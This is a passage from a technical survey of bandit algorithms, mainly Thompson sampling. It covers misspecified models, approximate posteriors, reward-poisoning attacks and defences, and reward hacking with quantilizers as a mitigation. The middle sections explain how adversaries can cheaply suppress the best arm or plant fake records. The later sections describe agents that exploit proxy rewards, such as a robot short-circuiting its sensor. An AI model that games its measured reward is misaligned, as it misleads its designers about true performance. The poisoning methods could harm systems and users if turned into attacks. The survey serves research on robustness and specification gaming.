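With thousands of arms, an agent can get by with fewer pulls if it describes each arm by d known features, such as an article's length and topic. A linear model assumes that an arm's average reward is a weighted sum of its features, so the agent only has to learn d weights. Suppose the best weights predict every arm's average reward to within ε.

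A model can be close in this sense and still lead the agent to choose the wrong arm forever. Suppose the model's only feature is 1 for arm A and 0.9 for arm B, and the true average rewards are 0.5 and 0.545. A weight of 0.55 predicts 0.55 and 0.495, so ε is 0.05. But every positive weight ranks A above B, and rewards from either arm indicate a positive weight. Thompson sampling therefore settles on A and loses 0.045 per round, or 450 over ten thousand rounds. This is the agreement case from the earlier classification, with the same wrong arm ranked first under a range of hypotheses.

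Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, prove an upper bound on regret for such problems. For k arms and T rounds, it is of order

√(dT log(kT)) + εT√d log T.

The first term is the usual loss from learning. The second is the loss from the approximation, and it grows linearly with the number of rounds. The algorithm works in phases and is not Thompson sampling. In each phase, it pulls a well-chosen set of arms, fits the weights and discards arms that look clearly worse before collecting more data on the rest. It does not need to know ε.

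The factor √d arises because the agent uses a few arms to predict many others. An error of ε on each measured arm can add up to an error of about ε√d on an untried arm. Lattimore and colleagues illustrate the trade-off between accuracy and the number of measurements with a noiseless example. With 100 features and ε = 0.001, measuring about 630 arms is always enough to find one within about 0.03 of the best. But for some sets of features, guaranteeing an arm within about 0.001 of the best takes more than 100,000 measurements on average.

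In these hard cases, one arm gives a reward and the others give none, and the features are so nearly unrelated that trying one arm reveals almost nothing about the rest. Van Roy and Dong (2019), in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, object that such features are uninformative, even though they allow accurate predictions. We can therefore conclude less from the example about well-designed features, but the basic loss remains, and it also occurs with the single feature above.

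Other algorithms suffer a similar loss. The available arms often change from round to round, as when a site shows different articles to different visitors. Lattimore and colleagues could handle changing arms only if the agent knew ε. According to *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026), Foster and colleagues removed this requirement in 2020, with an error term of order ε√d T in average regret. *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability* (2023) reports that Bogunovic and Krause obtained the same error term in 2021 for a method based on Gaussian processes, which can also model curved reward functions. They also proved that a loss of order εT is unavoidable in that setting.

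The known error term for Thompson sampling is larger. *Approximation Theory Based Methods for RKHS Bandits* (Takemori and Sato, 2020) analyses a version that widens the posterior by an amount that depends on ε, so the agent must know ε. The error term is of order εdT, up to logarithmic factors. With d = 100 features, ε = 0.001 and T = 10,000 rounds, this is 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with 100 for the other algorithms and 10 for the unavoidable loss.

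The additional factor of √d comes from the widening. An ordinary posterior narrows as if the linear model were exact. Takemori and Sato multiply its spread by an amount that grows roughly as ε√(dt) by round t, while the ordinary uncertainty about a typical chosen arm shrinks as √(d/t). The product is εd, so the spread of the draws stays at about that size however much data the agent collects. This protects the agent from false certainty but also makes it explore forever. The theorem gives only an upper bound for the modified rule, which may do better in practice, and does not cover ordinary Thompson sampling.

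### Errors in computing the posterior

An agent with the right model can also sample from the wrong distribution because it only approximates the posterior. If the agent recomputes the approximation as data come in, it can introduce a new error in every round, whereas a wrong prior is a single error at the start.

*Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) studies how error in the approximate posterior affects regret. It measures the error by α-divergence, a family of measures that includes KL divergence in both directions. Regret can grow linearly if the error stays constant instead of shrinking, even when that constant is small. The value of α determines which errors count as small, and therefore whether the agent explores too much or too little.

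When α = 1, the measure is the KL divergence of the approximation from the true posterior. It can be small even when the approximation keeps some probability on an option to which the true posterior gives none. Suppose the true posterior puts all its probability on arm A being best, but the approximation always gives arm B a 1% chance. The divergence is only 0.01, yet the agent pulls B in 1% of rounds forever. If A succeeds 60% of the time and B 50%, the expected regret from these pulls is 1,000 successes over a million rounds, compared with 68 for the main term of the standard bound.

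When α = 0, the two distributions swap places in the divergence. Variational inference, a common method for approximating posteriors, minimises this version. It heavily penalises putting probability on options that the true posterior has nearly ruled out, so over-exploration fades as evidence accumulates. With the divergence limited to 0.01, the approximation can give B a probability of at most about 0.16% when its true posterior probability is one in a million, and about 0.05% when it is one in a trillion.

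But this measure allows the approximation to drop an unlikely option entirely. If the true posterior gives B a 1% chance of being best and the approximation gives it none, the divergence is again 0.01. The agent never pulls B, so it gets no new data on B, and the approximation can keep excluding it. If B is the better arm, the agent loses 0.1 in every round.

Forced exploration fixes this second failure. If the agent picks an arm at random with probability 1/√t in round t, it makes about 200 random choices in ten thousand rounds and 2,000 in a million, a shrinking share of the total. With the resulting data, the true posterior probability that B is best eventually gets close to 1. An approximation that still gave B no probability would then have a very large divergence, so one that stays within the limit must give B more probability. Phan and colleagues show that for α ≤ 0, forced exploration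 guarantees sublinear regret even if the permitted error is a large constant.

It does not help in the same way when α is positive, because the agent already explores too much. Sublinear regret is then guaranteed only if the agent uses the approximation in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero.

These results concern errors that persist, but some approximations improve as data accumulate. Fan and Glynn show that when arms are nearly equal, drawing from a normal approximation to the posterior leads to the same limiting behaviour as drawing from the exact posterior. A bootstrap rule with no reward model also has this limiting behaviour. In each round, it resamples each arm's past rewards with replacement and pulls the arm with the highest resampled average.

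In the proof for the bootstrap rule, the agent chooses arms with fixed probabilities for a short initial period. Without this period, the rule can fail much as an approximation that drops an option does. If an arm's only recorded reward is a failure, every resample of that arm averages zero, and the agent can pull it again only in a tie.

For a neural network, the designer usually cannot tell which kind of error the approximation makes, because measuring the divergence would require the exact posterior. Good predictions on held-out data do not identify the error either, because an approximation that drops B can predict the rewards of A perfectly, and the agent is still collecting data only on A.

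## Rewards altered by interested parties

So far, the mistakes have come from the agent or its designer. Feedback can also be wrong because someone gains by changing it, such as a restaurant that wants more customers or a rival that wants it to have fewer. A corruption budget of C means that the sizes of all changes to observed rewards, added up over all rounds, total at most C. Regret here means regret in true reward.

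The damage an adversary can do with a given amount of reward tampering depends mainly on whether it raises a bad arm's rewards or lowers the best arm's. To make a bad arm look good, it must alter rewards by about as much in total as the agent loses. Making the best arm look bad takes very little tampering, and the agent's loss keeps growing with the number of rounds.

### Why the direction matters

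Suppose arm A has a true mean of 1, arm B has a true mean of 0, and the noise has variance 1, which the agent knows. An adversary who wants the agent to pull B can make B appear better by 1, either by adding 2 to every report on B or by subtracting 2 from every report on A. In both cases, Thompson sampling soon pulls B in nearly every round, and it pulls A only about 2 ln T times in T rounds.

| Rounds | Pulls of A | Total cost of raising B | Total cost of lowering A |
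|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 18 | about 20,000 | 37 |
| 1,000,000 | 28 | about 2,000,000 | 55 |

The adversary has to alter a reward only when the agent pulls the targeted arm. If it raises B's rewards until the agent prefers B, it has to keep altering them in nearly every round, but if it lowers A's rewards until the agent avoids A, it hardly ever has to alter one again. Over a million rounds, changes totalling 55 make the agent lose nearly a million in true reward.

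The direction of the tampering also matters after it stops. An agent that overrates B keeps pulling B, so honest reports gradually correct its estimate. But an agent that underrates A, like one with an overly pessimistic prior, rarely pulls A and so gets few honest reports about it. After 18 pulls of A with a reported average of −1, and thousands of pulls of B with an average of 0, it pulls A about once in 90,000 rounds.

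### Arms that pay to be chosen

*The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation* (Feng, Parkes and Xu, 2019) treats each arm as a player that wants the agent to pull it as often as possible. When pulled, arm i can change its own reported reward, but the total size of its changes cannot exceed its budget Bᵢ. It sees only its own history and cannot alter other arms' reports. In the paper's main example, a restaurant with a limited discount budget gives some diners discounts to improve its standing on a recommendation site.

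Their version of Thompson sampling pulls each arm once and then uses normally distributed beliefs. For noise of variance 1, they prove that its regret in true reward is at most

the sum over the worse arms of max(6Bᵢ, 72 ln T / Δᵢ),

plus a term of order ln T / Δᵢ for each of those arms, where Δᵢ is again the gap to the best arm. If the gaps are fixed, the total budget is B and there are K arms, regret is therefore of the order of B or K ln T, whichever is larger. UCB and epsilon-greedy (with a shrinking share of random pulls) have bounds of the same order. The bounds hold however the arms time their spending.

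An arm that inflates its reported rewards can do only limited harm because each pull dilutes the inflation. If the arm has added a total of β to its reports over n pulls, it has raised its average by β/n. If its true mean is Δ below the best arm's, it can look better than the best arm only while β/n is greater than Δ, or for about β/Δ pulls. The agent loses an average of Δ on each of those pulls, so the total loss is about β. When Δ is smaller, the same β gains the arm more pulls, but the agent loses less on each one.

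Feng and colleagues simulated three arms with means of 5, 8 and 10 and a noise standard deviation of 1, in 100 trials of 10,000 rounds each. The two worse arms each had a budget of 0, 10 or 100. By the dilution argument, a budget of 100 each should keep the arm with mean 8 ahead for about 50 pulls and the arm with mean 5 ahead for about 20. The resulting regret would be 50 × 2 + 20 × 5 = 200, equal to the total budget, while the explicit part of the theorem's bound is 1,200.

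In the simulations, regret rose roughly in proportion to the total budget. With budgets of 10, ordinary learning contributed more to regret than the manipulation did. With budgets of 100, regret climbed early and then became almost flat. Thompson sampling did better than UCB and epsilon-greedy. Giving the best arm a budget as well made little difference, because the agent pulls that arm so often that any addition is soon diluted.

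A loss proportional to the budget is unavoidable for these rules. If every worse arm spends its whole budget the first time the agent pulls it, regret is at least

Δ_min × (the sum of Bᵢ / (2Δᵢ) over the worse arms),

minus a logarithmic term, where Δ_min is the smallest gap. With budgets of 100 in the simulated problem, this expression is 70. Under UCB, spending everything at once is each arm's best strategy whatever the others do, so the loss remains even when all the arms play optimally. Feng and colleagues leave open whether the same is true of Thompson sampling.

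These guarantees assume that nobody lowers the best arm's reports. This is a natural assumption if arms can change only their own reports, since the best arm has no reason to make itself look worse. It also fits some honest biases. Companies sometimes pay users to try unfamiliar options, and field experiments have found that paid users tend to give higher ratings. Feng and colleagues report that other researchers used their result to show that bandit algorithms can withstand this bias because it only raises ratings. But the assumption fails if a restaurant can post bad reviews of its rivals. The guarantees also depend on the budget, because inflation that recurs without limit at every pull, like the faulty counter's, is never diluted.

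### Suppressing the best arm

Jun, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, consider an adversary that sees which arm the agent pulled and the resulting reward, and can change that reward before the agent receives it. The adversary doesn't know the arms' true means at the start. Jun and colleagues prove that it can still make UCB and epsilon-greedy agents choose an inferior arm in all but a vanishing share of rounds, while changing rewards by a total amount that grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

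In one simulation by Jun and colleagues, an epsilon-greedy agent chose between two arms whose mean rewards differed by 0.1. It pulled the worse arm in 6 of 10,000 rounds without interference and in 9,994 with it. In another, a UCB agent played ten million rounds and pulled the worse arm 156 times without interference and in all except two rounds with it. Jun and colleagues point out that someone could use such interference in a clinical trial to steer most patients towards a particular treatment, or to make researchers draw the wrong conclusion about whether it works.

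They left Thompson sampling for future work. Liu and Shroff (2019) then proved in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* that an adversary can successfully attack any algorithm with logarithmic regret, even without knowing which algorithm the agent uses, by making changes to the rewards whose total size grows only logarithmically over time. Thompson sampling has logarithmic regret under the standard assumptions, so it is vulnerable too.

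This vulnerability follows from low regret, the property that makes an algorithm good. To keep regret low, the agent must stop pulling an arm soon after it starts to look worse, and it cannot tell whether tampering is the cause. Suppose the agent's regret is at most R in problems without tampering where the gap between two arms is Δ. If an adversary lowers the better arm's reported rewards by 2Δ, that arm appears worse by Δ. The agent then pulls it at most R/Δ times on average, and the adversary changes the reward by 2Δ each time, so a total change of about 2R is enough to mislead the agent. In the earlier table, R is about 18 at 10,000 rounds and the total change is 37.

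An agent that learns more slowly is harder to mislead, but it also loses more when nobody interferes. Suppose the agent in that example had to pull each arm in at least 1% of rounds. Misleading it for a million rounds would cost at least 20,000 instead of 55. If nobody interfered, though, its forced pulls of B would lose 10,000, compared with a total regret of about 28 without forced pulls.

Thompson sampling's smooth response to small changes doesn't help much either. Ou and colleagues' bound limits the effect of one altered reward, but an adversary with a budget can alter many, and the effects add up.

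The easiest rule to mislead depends on what the adversary knows. In tests, Liu and Shroff's general attack method needed less manipulation against Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy than against UCB. They attribute this to Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy settling on an arm quickly, while UCB keeps exploring. The ranking changes if the adversary can exploit the details of a particular rule. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, proved that the minimum manipulation needed over T rounds is of order √(log T) against UCB and log T against epsilon-greedy. At a million rounds these are about 4 and 14, ignoring constants. A UCB agent avoids an arm for a long time once its score is low enough, whereas an epsilon-greedy agent keeps returning to it at random, and the adversary has to intervene each time. Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Suppression*,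 report that Zuo later found a way to mislead Thompson sampling with near-minimal manipulation as well.

### Adversaries that act before the choice

The adversary in these results acts after it has seen the agent's choice. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, study an adversary that knows the agent's past choices and the reward each arm would give in the current round, but must set the reported rewards for all the arms before the agent chooses. The amount of corruption in a round is the largest change to any arm's reward, even if the agent pulls a different arm. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) calls corruption weak if the adversary must commit before the agent's choice and strong if it can act afterward.

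In the example with means of 1 and 0, an adversary that must choose its changes before seeing which arm the agent pulls, and so lowers A by 2 in every round, makes changes totaling 20,000 over 10,000 rounds instead of 37. It could avoid most of these changes if it knew when the agent would pull A. A UCB agent's history determines its next choice, so anyone who knows the rule and the history can predict it. Random choice prevents such prediction, and the algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues relies on this randomness.

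But the randomness of ordinary Thompson sampling is not enough protection. Xu, Wang and Singh (2024), in *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks*, cite earlier work showing that the best-known bandit algorithms can fail even against an adversary that must commit first. Early corruption can have lasting effects, as in the example with arms A and B. Xu and colleagues also argue that strong corruption is the more realistic threat, since a malicious user of a recommendation site, for example, sees the recommendation before deciding what feedback to leave.

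Algorithms designed for weak corruption improved quickly. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) compares two regret bounds for K arms, where C is the corruption budget and Δᵢ is the gap between arm i and the best arm. The bound that Lykouris and colleagues proved in 2018 is of order KC × Σ(1/Δᵢ), so corruption multiplies the regret of ordinary learning. A year later, other researchers reduced this to KC + Σ(1/Δᵢ). With ten arms, nine of them worse than the best by 0.1, and a corruption budget of 100, the expressions give 90,000 and 1,090, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the adversary can only inflate the rewards of the worse arms, Feng and colleagues' bound for ordinary Thompson sampling is better still, because its corruption term is of order C rather than KC.

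### Altered and invented records

Many systems learn in batches rather than after every choice. A news site might store a day's clicks and update its recommendations overnight, so someone with access to the stored data could change it first. Liu and Shroff consider an adversary that wants the agent to choose a particular arm immediately after the update. They prove that, for Thompson sampling with normally distributed rewards, the adversary can alter any set of stored rewards so that the agent picks that arm with any desired probability below 1.

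Thompson sampling was not safe from attack, although they had some reason to expect otherwise. Epsilon-greedy and UCB act on simple averages, while the probability that Thompson sampling picks a given arm has no simple formula when there are many arms, which made the problem harder to analyse. They tested the three rules in a problem with five arms, where the adversary promoted the worst arm after 1,000 rounds. All of the attacks succeeded in 1,000 trials. The changes to the rewards, measured by the square root of the sum of their squares, were less than 5% of the size of the original rewards for Thompson sampling, less than 10% for epsilon-greedy and less than 2% for UCB.

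Raising and lowering an arm's estimated reward differ less here, because the agent has already made its pulls and the adversary only needs to control the next choice. The adversary can easily shift the estimate in either direction when the arm has few records. Raising an estimate takes a lot of tampering when the effect has to last through many rounds of honest feedback.

Zeng and colleagues study this longer-lasting kind of inflation. In their model, the adversary can add fake records before the system starts, but all later feedback is honest. Every fake rating must lie within the allowed range. If the promoted arm's true mean is well above the lowest possible rating, the adversary needs on the order of K log T fake records against UCB, and discrediting the other arms is enough. If the true mean is close to the lowest rating, the adversary cannot make the other arms look clearly worse, because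 no rating can go below the minimum. It then has to add high fake ratings for the promoted arm, which honest feedback gradually dilutes.

In that case, the number of fake records needed rises to order T^(2/3) × (K log T)^(1/3) for K arms and T rounds. With ten arms, a million rounds and ratings of 0 or 1, the main term of Zeng and colleagues' formula comes to about 124,000 fake records, or one for every eight rounds. In their tests on film ratings, only 11 of 669 raters had given the promoted film four stars or more, but after the attack a UCB agent recommended it in every round. They extend the method to Thompson sampling, though their exact results on the number of fake records are for UCB. They also assume that the agent starts with few genuine records and trusts all the records it receives. They suggest that filtering or auditing the initial data might help, but do not test this.

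### Optimistic posteriors

Xu and colleagues defend Thompson sampling against strong corruption by changing the posterior. For each arm, the agent works out what it would believe if an adversary had used the entire budget to lower that arm's rewards. Let S be the sum of the rewards reported for an arm, k the number of times the agent has pulled it, and C̄ an allowance that the designer sets. In each round, the agent draws a value for the arm from a normal distribution with

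mean (S + C̄)/(k + 1) and variance 1/(k + 1).

It then pulls the arm with the highest draw as usual. Setting C̄ to zero gives ordinary Thompson sampling.

If the allowance is at least as large as the true budget, suppression cannot push the centre of the best arm's distribution below its value under honest reports. The worse arms receive the same allowance, but it adds only C̄/(k + 1) to their means, so its effect shrinks as the agent pulls them. The defence therefore inflates every arm's mean to cancel any hidden suppression, and inflation is an error that more pulls correct.

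In the example with means of 1 and 0, changes totalling 37 misled ordinary Thompson sampling for 10,000 rounds. With C̄ = 37, B's allowance keeps it competitive for about 37 pulls, so the agent loses about 37 in reward. If the adversary uses its changes to inflate B's rewards instead, B stays competitive for about 74 pulls and the loss is about 74. Neither figure includes the reward lost through ordinary learning, but both are far below the almost 10,000 an undefended agent would lose.

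For N arms with rewards between 0 and 1, Xu and colleagues prove that regret is at most of order

√(NT ln N) + N C̄ + N,

provided that the true corruption budget C is no larger than C̄. A designer who knows C can set C̄ = C, and the loss from corruption then grows linearly with the budget.

A designer who does not know C can set C̄ = √(T ln N / N). This is the largest allowance that does not increase the order of the bound, because it makes N C̄ equal to √(NT ln N). With ten arms and a million rounds, the allowance is about 480, and regret is of order 4,800 as long as total corruption stays below that level. Above it, the only remaining bound is the trivial one, a regret of at most 1 per round.

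This allowance adds to the agent's regret even if nobody tampers with the rewards. If each of nine worse arms is 0.1 below the best, the agent needs about 4,800 pulls of each to outweigh an allowance of 480. It loses roughly 480 on each arm, or about 4,300 in total. Some such loss is unavoidable. If tampering of about 2R can mislead an agent whose regret is R without tampering, a rule that withstands a budget of 480 must have a regret of at least about 240 in some problem without tampering. Xu and colleagues' result is consistent with Liu and Shroff's because Xu and colleagues' agent gives up logarithmic regret for protection.

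The figure of 480 shows only how the tolerated corruption scales, because the proof multiplies one of the logarithmic terms by more than 10²⁹, which makes the bound larger than any loss the agent could suffer. Xu and colleagues therefore ran simulations with five arms and 5,000 rounds, repeating each one ten times. For this problem, the formula for an unknown budget gives an allowance of about 40. Under attacks with a budget of 25, UCB and ordinary Thompson sampling kept losing reward, while the regret of the robust versions grew slowly after an initial period. As the budget grew, regret increased almost linearly in the version that knew the budget, but in the version that didn't, it stayed low up to a threshold and then rose sharply.

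The defence also makes the agent retry arms with very bad records, in case the records are false. This makes sense only if no single pull can do lasting harm.

Xu and colleagues use a different method when the agent predicts rewards from features that change from round to round. A report on an unusual combination of features can shift the agent's estimates a lot, so the agent gives such reports less weight. With d features, regret is of order d√(dT) + d√d × C, up to logarithmic factors. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) describes d√T + dC as the optimal bound, which a UCB-type algorithm reached in 2022. Thompson sampling's bound is worse by a factor of √d, or 5 when there are 25 features. The difference was much smaller in Xu and colleagues' simulations with five features. Their algorithm did slightly worse than the UCB-type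 algorithm when both knew the budget, and significantly better when neither did.

### Other ways to limit corruption

*Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) defines the adversary's budget as the number of corrupted rounds, rather than the total size of the changes. The adversary picks these rounds in advance and can replace both the rewards and the information the agent sees before choosing. This definition suits cases where a few accounts are entirely fake, while a limit on total size better suits many small distortions.

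*Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (2026) studies agents that may favour one arm over another only if the evidence justifies it. False reports make comparisons between arms less certain, so they could lead an agent to treat an arm unfairly. The paper's algorithms therefore demand stronger evidence before they favour an arm. For one class of reward functions, they also collect data in longer batches, so that a fixed amount of corruption has less effect on each estimate. The algorithms assume that the designer knows the corruption budget. When it is unknown, the paper suggests using an upper estimate that changes over time.

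In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, an opponent can also change the true rewards from round to round. Corruption differs from such a change because the agent's regret depends on the true rewards, not the altered reports. An adversary that has seen the agent's choice can also alter the reports so that no single set of true rewards fixed beforehand would match them.

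Corruption can also invalidate the conclusions people draw from an agent's data. Halder, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization*, modify EXP3, an algorithm that adjusts each arm's probability directly without a model of how rewards arise. Their version keeps every arm's probability above a minimum and makes each arm's share of pulls more predictable. They prove that standard confidence intervals for the arms' means remain valid in the long run if total corruption grows more slowly than √T, and that regret is still sublinear. This protection comes with a large regret bound, roughly 130,000, or 0.13 per round, for two arms, a million rounds and total corruption of up to about 63.

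## A measured reward that differs from the intended one

The defences against tampering assume a limit on the total change to the rewards. When a measure counts the wrong thing, the total error grows without limit because the error recurs at every pull. The agent observes and learns from a proxy reward. If the proxy favours a different arm from the true reward, which the designer intends, Thompson sampling settles on the wrong arm, as it did with the faulty counter.

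### Converging on an exploit

Suppose an honest arm succeeds in 70% of rounds by both the proxy and the true measure. A second arm, the exploit, succeeds in 80% of rounds by the proxy but only 30% by the true measure. For the proxy rewards, the main term of Agrawal and Goyal's bound gives the following estimates.

| Rounds | Pulls of the honest arm | Regret in proxy reward | Regret in true reward |
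|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 327 | 33 | about 3,900 |
| 1,000,000 | 490 | 49 | about 400,000 |

Once the agent has settled on the exploit, it loses 0.4 of true reward per round. Choosing by coin toss would lose only 0.2.

A stronger guarantee on proxy regret raises the minimum true regret. If the agent's proxy regret over T rounds is at most R, it pulls the honest arm at most R/0.1 times on average, because each such pull adds 0.1 to proxy regret. Each remaining pull adds 0.4 to true regret, so true regret is at least 0.4 × (T − R/0.1), which rises as R falls.

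True reward can also improve before it gets worse. If we add a useless arm that succeeds 20% of the time by both measures, an agent that pulls all three arms equally has an average true reward of 0.4. It needs only about 11 pulls to give up on the useless arm, which raises the average to 0.5 while it still divides its pulls equally between the other two. As it learns to prefer the exploit, the average falls to 0.3. The proxy average rises throughout, from 0.57 to 0.75 to 0.8, so a designer who checked the true reward only early on would think learning was going well.

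Bounds that assume a limited amount of total distortion do not help here. The exploit's measured reward exceeds its true reward by 0.5 per pull on average, so the total distortion reaches about 4,800 over 10,000 rounds. A bound of that order is larger than the agent's actual loss.

### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when improving a proxy could make the true reward worse. They compare policies, which here can choose actions at random. Two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

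J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the policies' expected total rewards under the two functions. One function may be indifferent between policies that the other ranks, but they must never rank two policies in opposite orders.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no option that scores higher on it is worth less to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which is worth twice as much to the owner.

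It is much harder for a proxy to be unhackable when policies can choose arms at random. Suppose three arms have true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and proxy rewards of 0, 0 and 1. The proxy never ranks two arms in the wrong order. But pulling the third arm 40% of the time and the first 60% of the time earns an average of 0.4 in both true and proxy reward, while always pulling the second arm earns 0.5 in true reward and 0 in proxy reward. The random policy has a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward, so this pair of reward functions is hackable.

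Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is indifferent between all policies. The result also holds over only the policies that are close to optimal or nearly deterministic. It does not hold for finite sets of policies, where a useful unhackable proxy always exists. Thompson sampling mixes its actions, and the mixture changes as it learns, so its designer cannot rely on the result for finite sets.

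Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if no learner would find the policies it misranks. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and hacking occurs if optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy.

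This can happen even when the proxy and true reward are strongly correlated. Suppose the base policy pulls the exploit in 1% of rounds and splits the rest equally between the honest and useless arms. The correlation is then 0.98. The base policy earns an average true reward of 0.45, while an agent that maximises the proxy earns 0.3.

### The corrupted reward channel

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, model the gap between the two rewards directly. Their agent moves between states, each of which has a true reward between 0 and 1. A corruption function C turns the true reward of state s into the observed one:

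observed reward(s) = Cₛ(true reward(s)).

If C leaves a state's reward unchanged, the agent observes the true reward there. Regret is measured in true reward. The model covers a mistaken objective, a broken sensor and an agent that takes over its own reward signal. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. In another, based on a real experiment, an agent in a boat-racing game circles a lagoon hitting the same targets and loses every race.

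Without an assumption about C, no agent can guarantee good performance. Everitt and colleagues prove that if every combination of true rewards and corruption is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r but the reported rewards stay the same. In the mirror of the two-arm example, the honest arm's true average is 0.3 and the exploit's is 0.7. An agent behaves the same way in both worlds because it sees the same reports, so its average losses in the two worlds add up to 0.4 per round. It must therefore lose at least 0.2 per round in one of them. Choosing between the arms by coin toss loses an average of 0.2 per round in each.

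Everitt and colleagues then assume that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. An agent that treats reported rewards only as evidence and maximises expected true reward may still miss almost all the available reward. After exploring, it settles on the state that looks best given its prior, but the same reports could come from a world where that state is corrupt and has the lowest true reward. With 100 states open to corruption, worst-case regret approaches 0.99 per step.

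These agents fail because they learn about each state's reward only by being in that state, so they never get evidence that a corrupt state's observed reward is wrong. Bandit agents likewise learn about an arm's reward only by pulling that arm. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which the agent can also learn about a state's reward while in other states. For example, the robot might ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

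If at most q states distort what the agent observes, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing that reward from more than 2q states and taking the majority value. One observation from a state known not to distort is also enough. Under these conditions, an agent that maximises expected true reward has sublinear regret. But the majority vote works only if the error depends on the state the agent observes from. It fails for the news site that counts clicks, because every observation there uses the same wrong measure.

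### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizers limit how hard an agent pursues the proxy. The designer supplies a base distribution over actions, such as how often people take each one. According to *New paper* (2015), a summary from MIRI, where Taylor worked, the agent ranks actions by expected proxy utility and picks at random from the top share q of the distribution. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the most important property for safety, which is that the quantilizer takes an action with probability at most D(a)/q, where D(a) is the action's probability under the base distribution.

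Suppose people choose the exploit once in a thousand actions, and their other actions are honest, with success rates spread evenly between 50% and 70%. An agent that knows the average proxy reward of every action gets the following results.

| Top share q | Chance of choosing the exploit | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 0.1% | 0.60 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.69 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.66 |
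| 0.2% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0.30 |

Some selection helps, because it removes poor honest actions faster than it adds exploits. Too much selection leaves little except the exploit.

If the proxy never understates the true reward, and overstates it by an average of k under the base distribution, the quantilizer's expected true reward is at least its expected proxy reward minus k/q. In the example, k is 0.0005, so with q = 10% the proxy overstates the quantilizer's expected reward by at most 0.005. Taylor proved that no other rule gives a better worst-case guarantee under these assumptions. The guarantee disappears if the proxy can also understate rewards without limit. A large hidden benefit in a low-ranked action could then offset a large hidden harm in a high-ranked one. The base distribution would still do well on average, but the quantilizer would get only the harm. Carey shows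 that only imitation has a guarantee in that case.

Thompson sampling becomes less random as evidence accumulates, but a quantilizer does not. After 100 pulls of each arm at the expected success rates, Thompson sampling chooses the honest arm about 5% of the time, and after 1,000 pulls of each, about once in ten million rounds. A 10% quantilizer with the base distribution above never chooses the exploit more than 1% of the time, however strong the evidence that it scores well. This limit holds because the base distribution describes which actions are normal, and proxy data do not change it, whereas they can override Thompson sampling's prior about rewards.

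A quantilizer's protection therefore comes from its base distribution as much as from its randomness. If that distribution gives the honest arm and the exploit 50% probability each, a quantilizer with q = 50% always picks the exploit.

Everitt and colleagues analyse a version that needs no human examples. The agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. With 1,000 states, of which at most one is corrupt, the best δ is about 0.97. Under their assumption about high rewards, at least 32 states qualify, so the agent picks the corrupt one at most about 3% of the time, and its regret is at most about 0.06 per step.

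Ordinary random exploration does not have this effect, because it chooses among actions rather than states. If one action leads to an honest state and 99 lead to the same corrupt state, a random action leads to the corrupt state 99% of the time, whereas a random choice between the two states selects it half the time.

Everitt and colleagues tested this in a small grid with one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 and one corrupt tile, whose observed reward was 1 but whose true reward was 0. They ran each agent 100 times for a million steps. Q-learning is a standard method that estimates the value of each action. In this test, it made 10% of its moves at random. Softmax chooses actions with higher estimated values more often. The last column shows what an agent would earn by choosing evenly among the goal and corrupt tiles.

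| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilizers with three thresholds | Even choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 to 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.50 to 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.67 to 0.77 | 0.72 |

The quantilizers earned far more true reward, but their results varied widely between runs because an agent that picks the corrupt tile stays there. With one goal tile, they also did worse than an even choice, and the threshold the theory recommends did worst.

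Carey tested quantilizers that learned from human play in three modified games. A conventional learner exploited the proxy reward in all three and earned less true reward than the quantilizers. But the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation in two of the games. A quantilizer with q = 1% clearly beat imitation only in the third, a hopping task. The theoretical guarantee applied only to the pinball game, one of the two where imitation did better.

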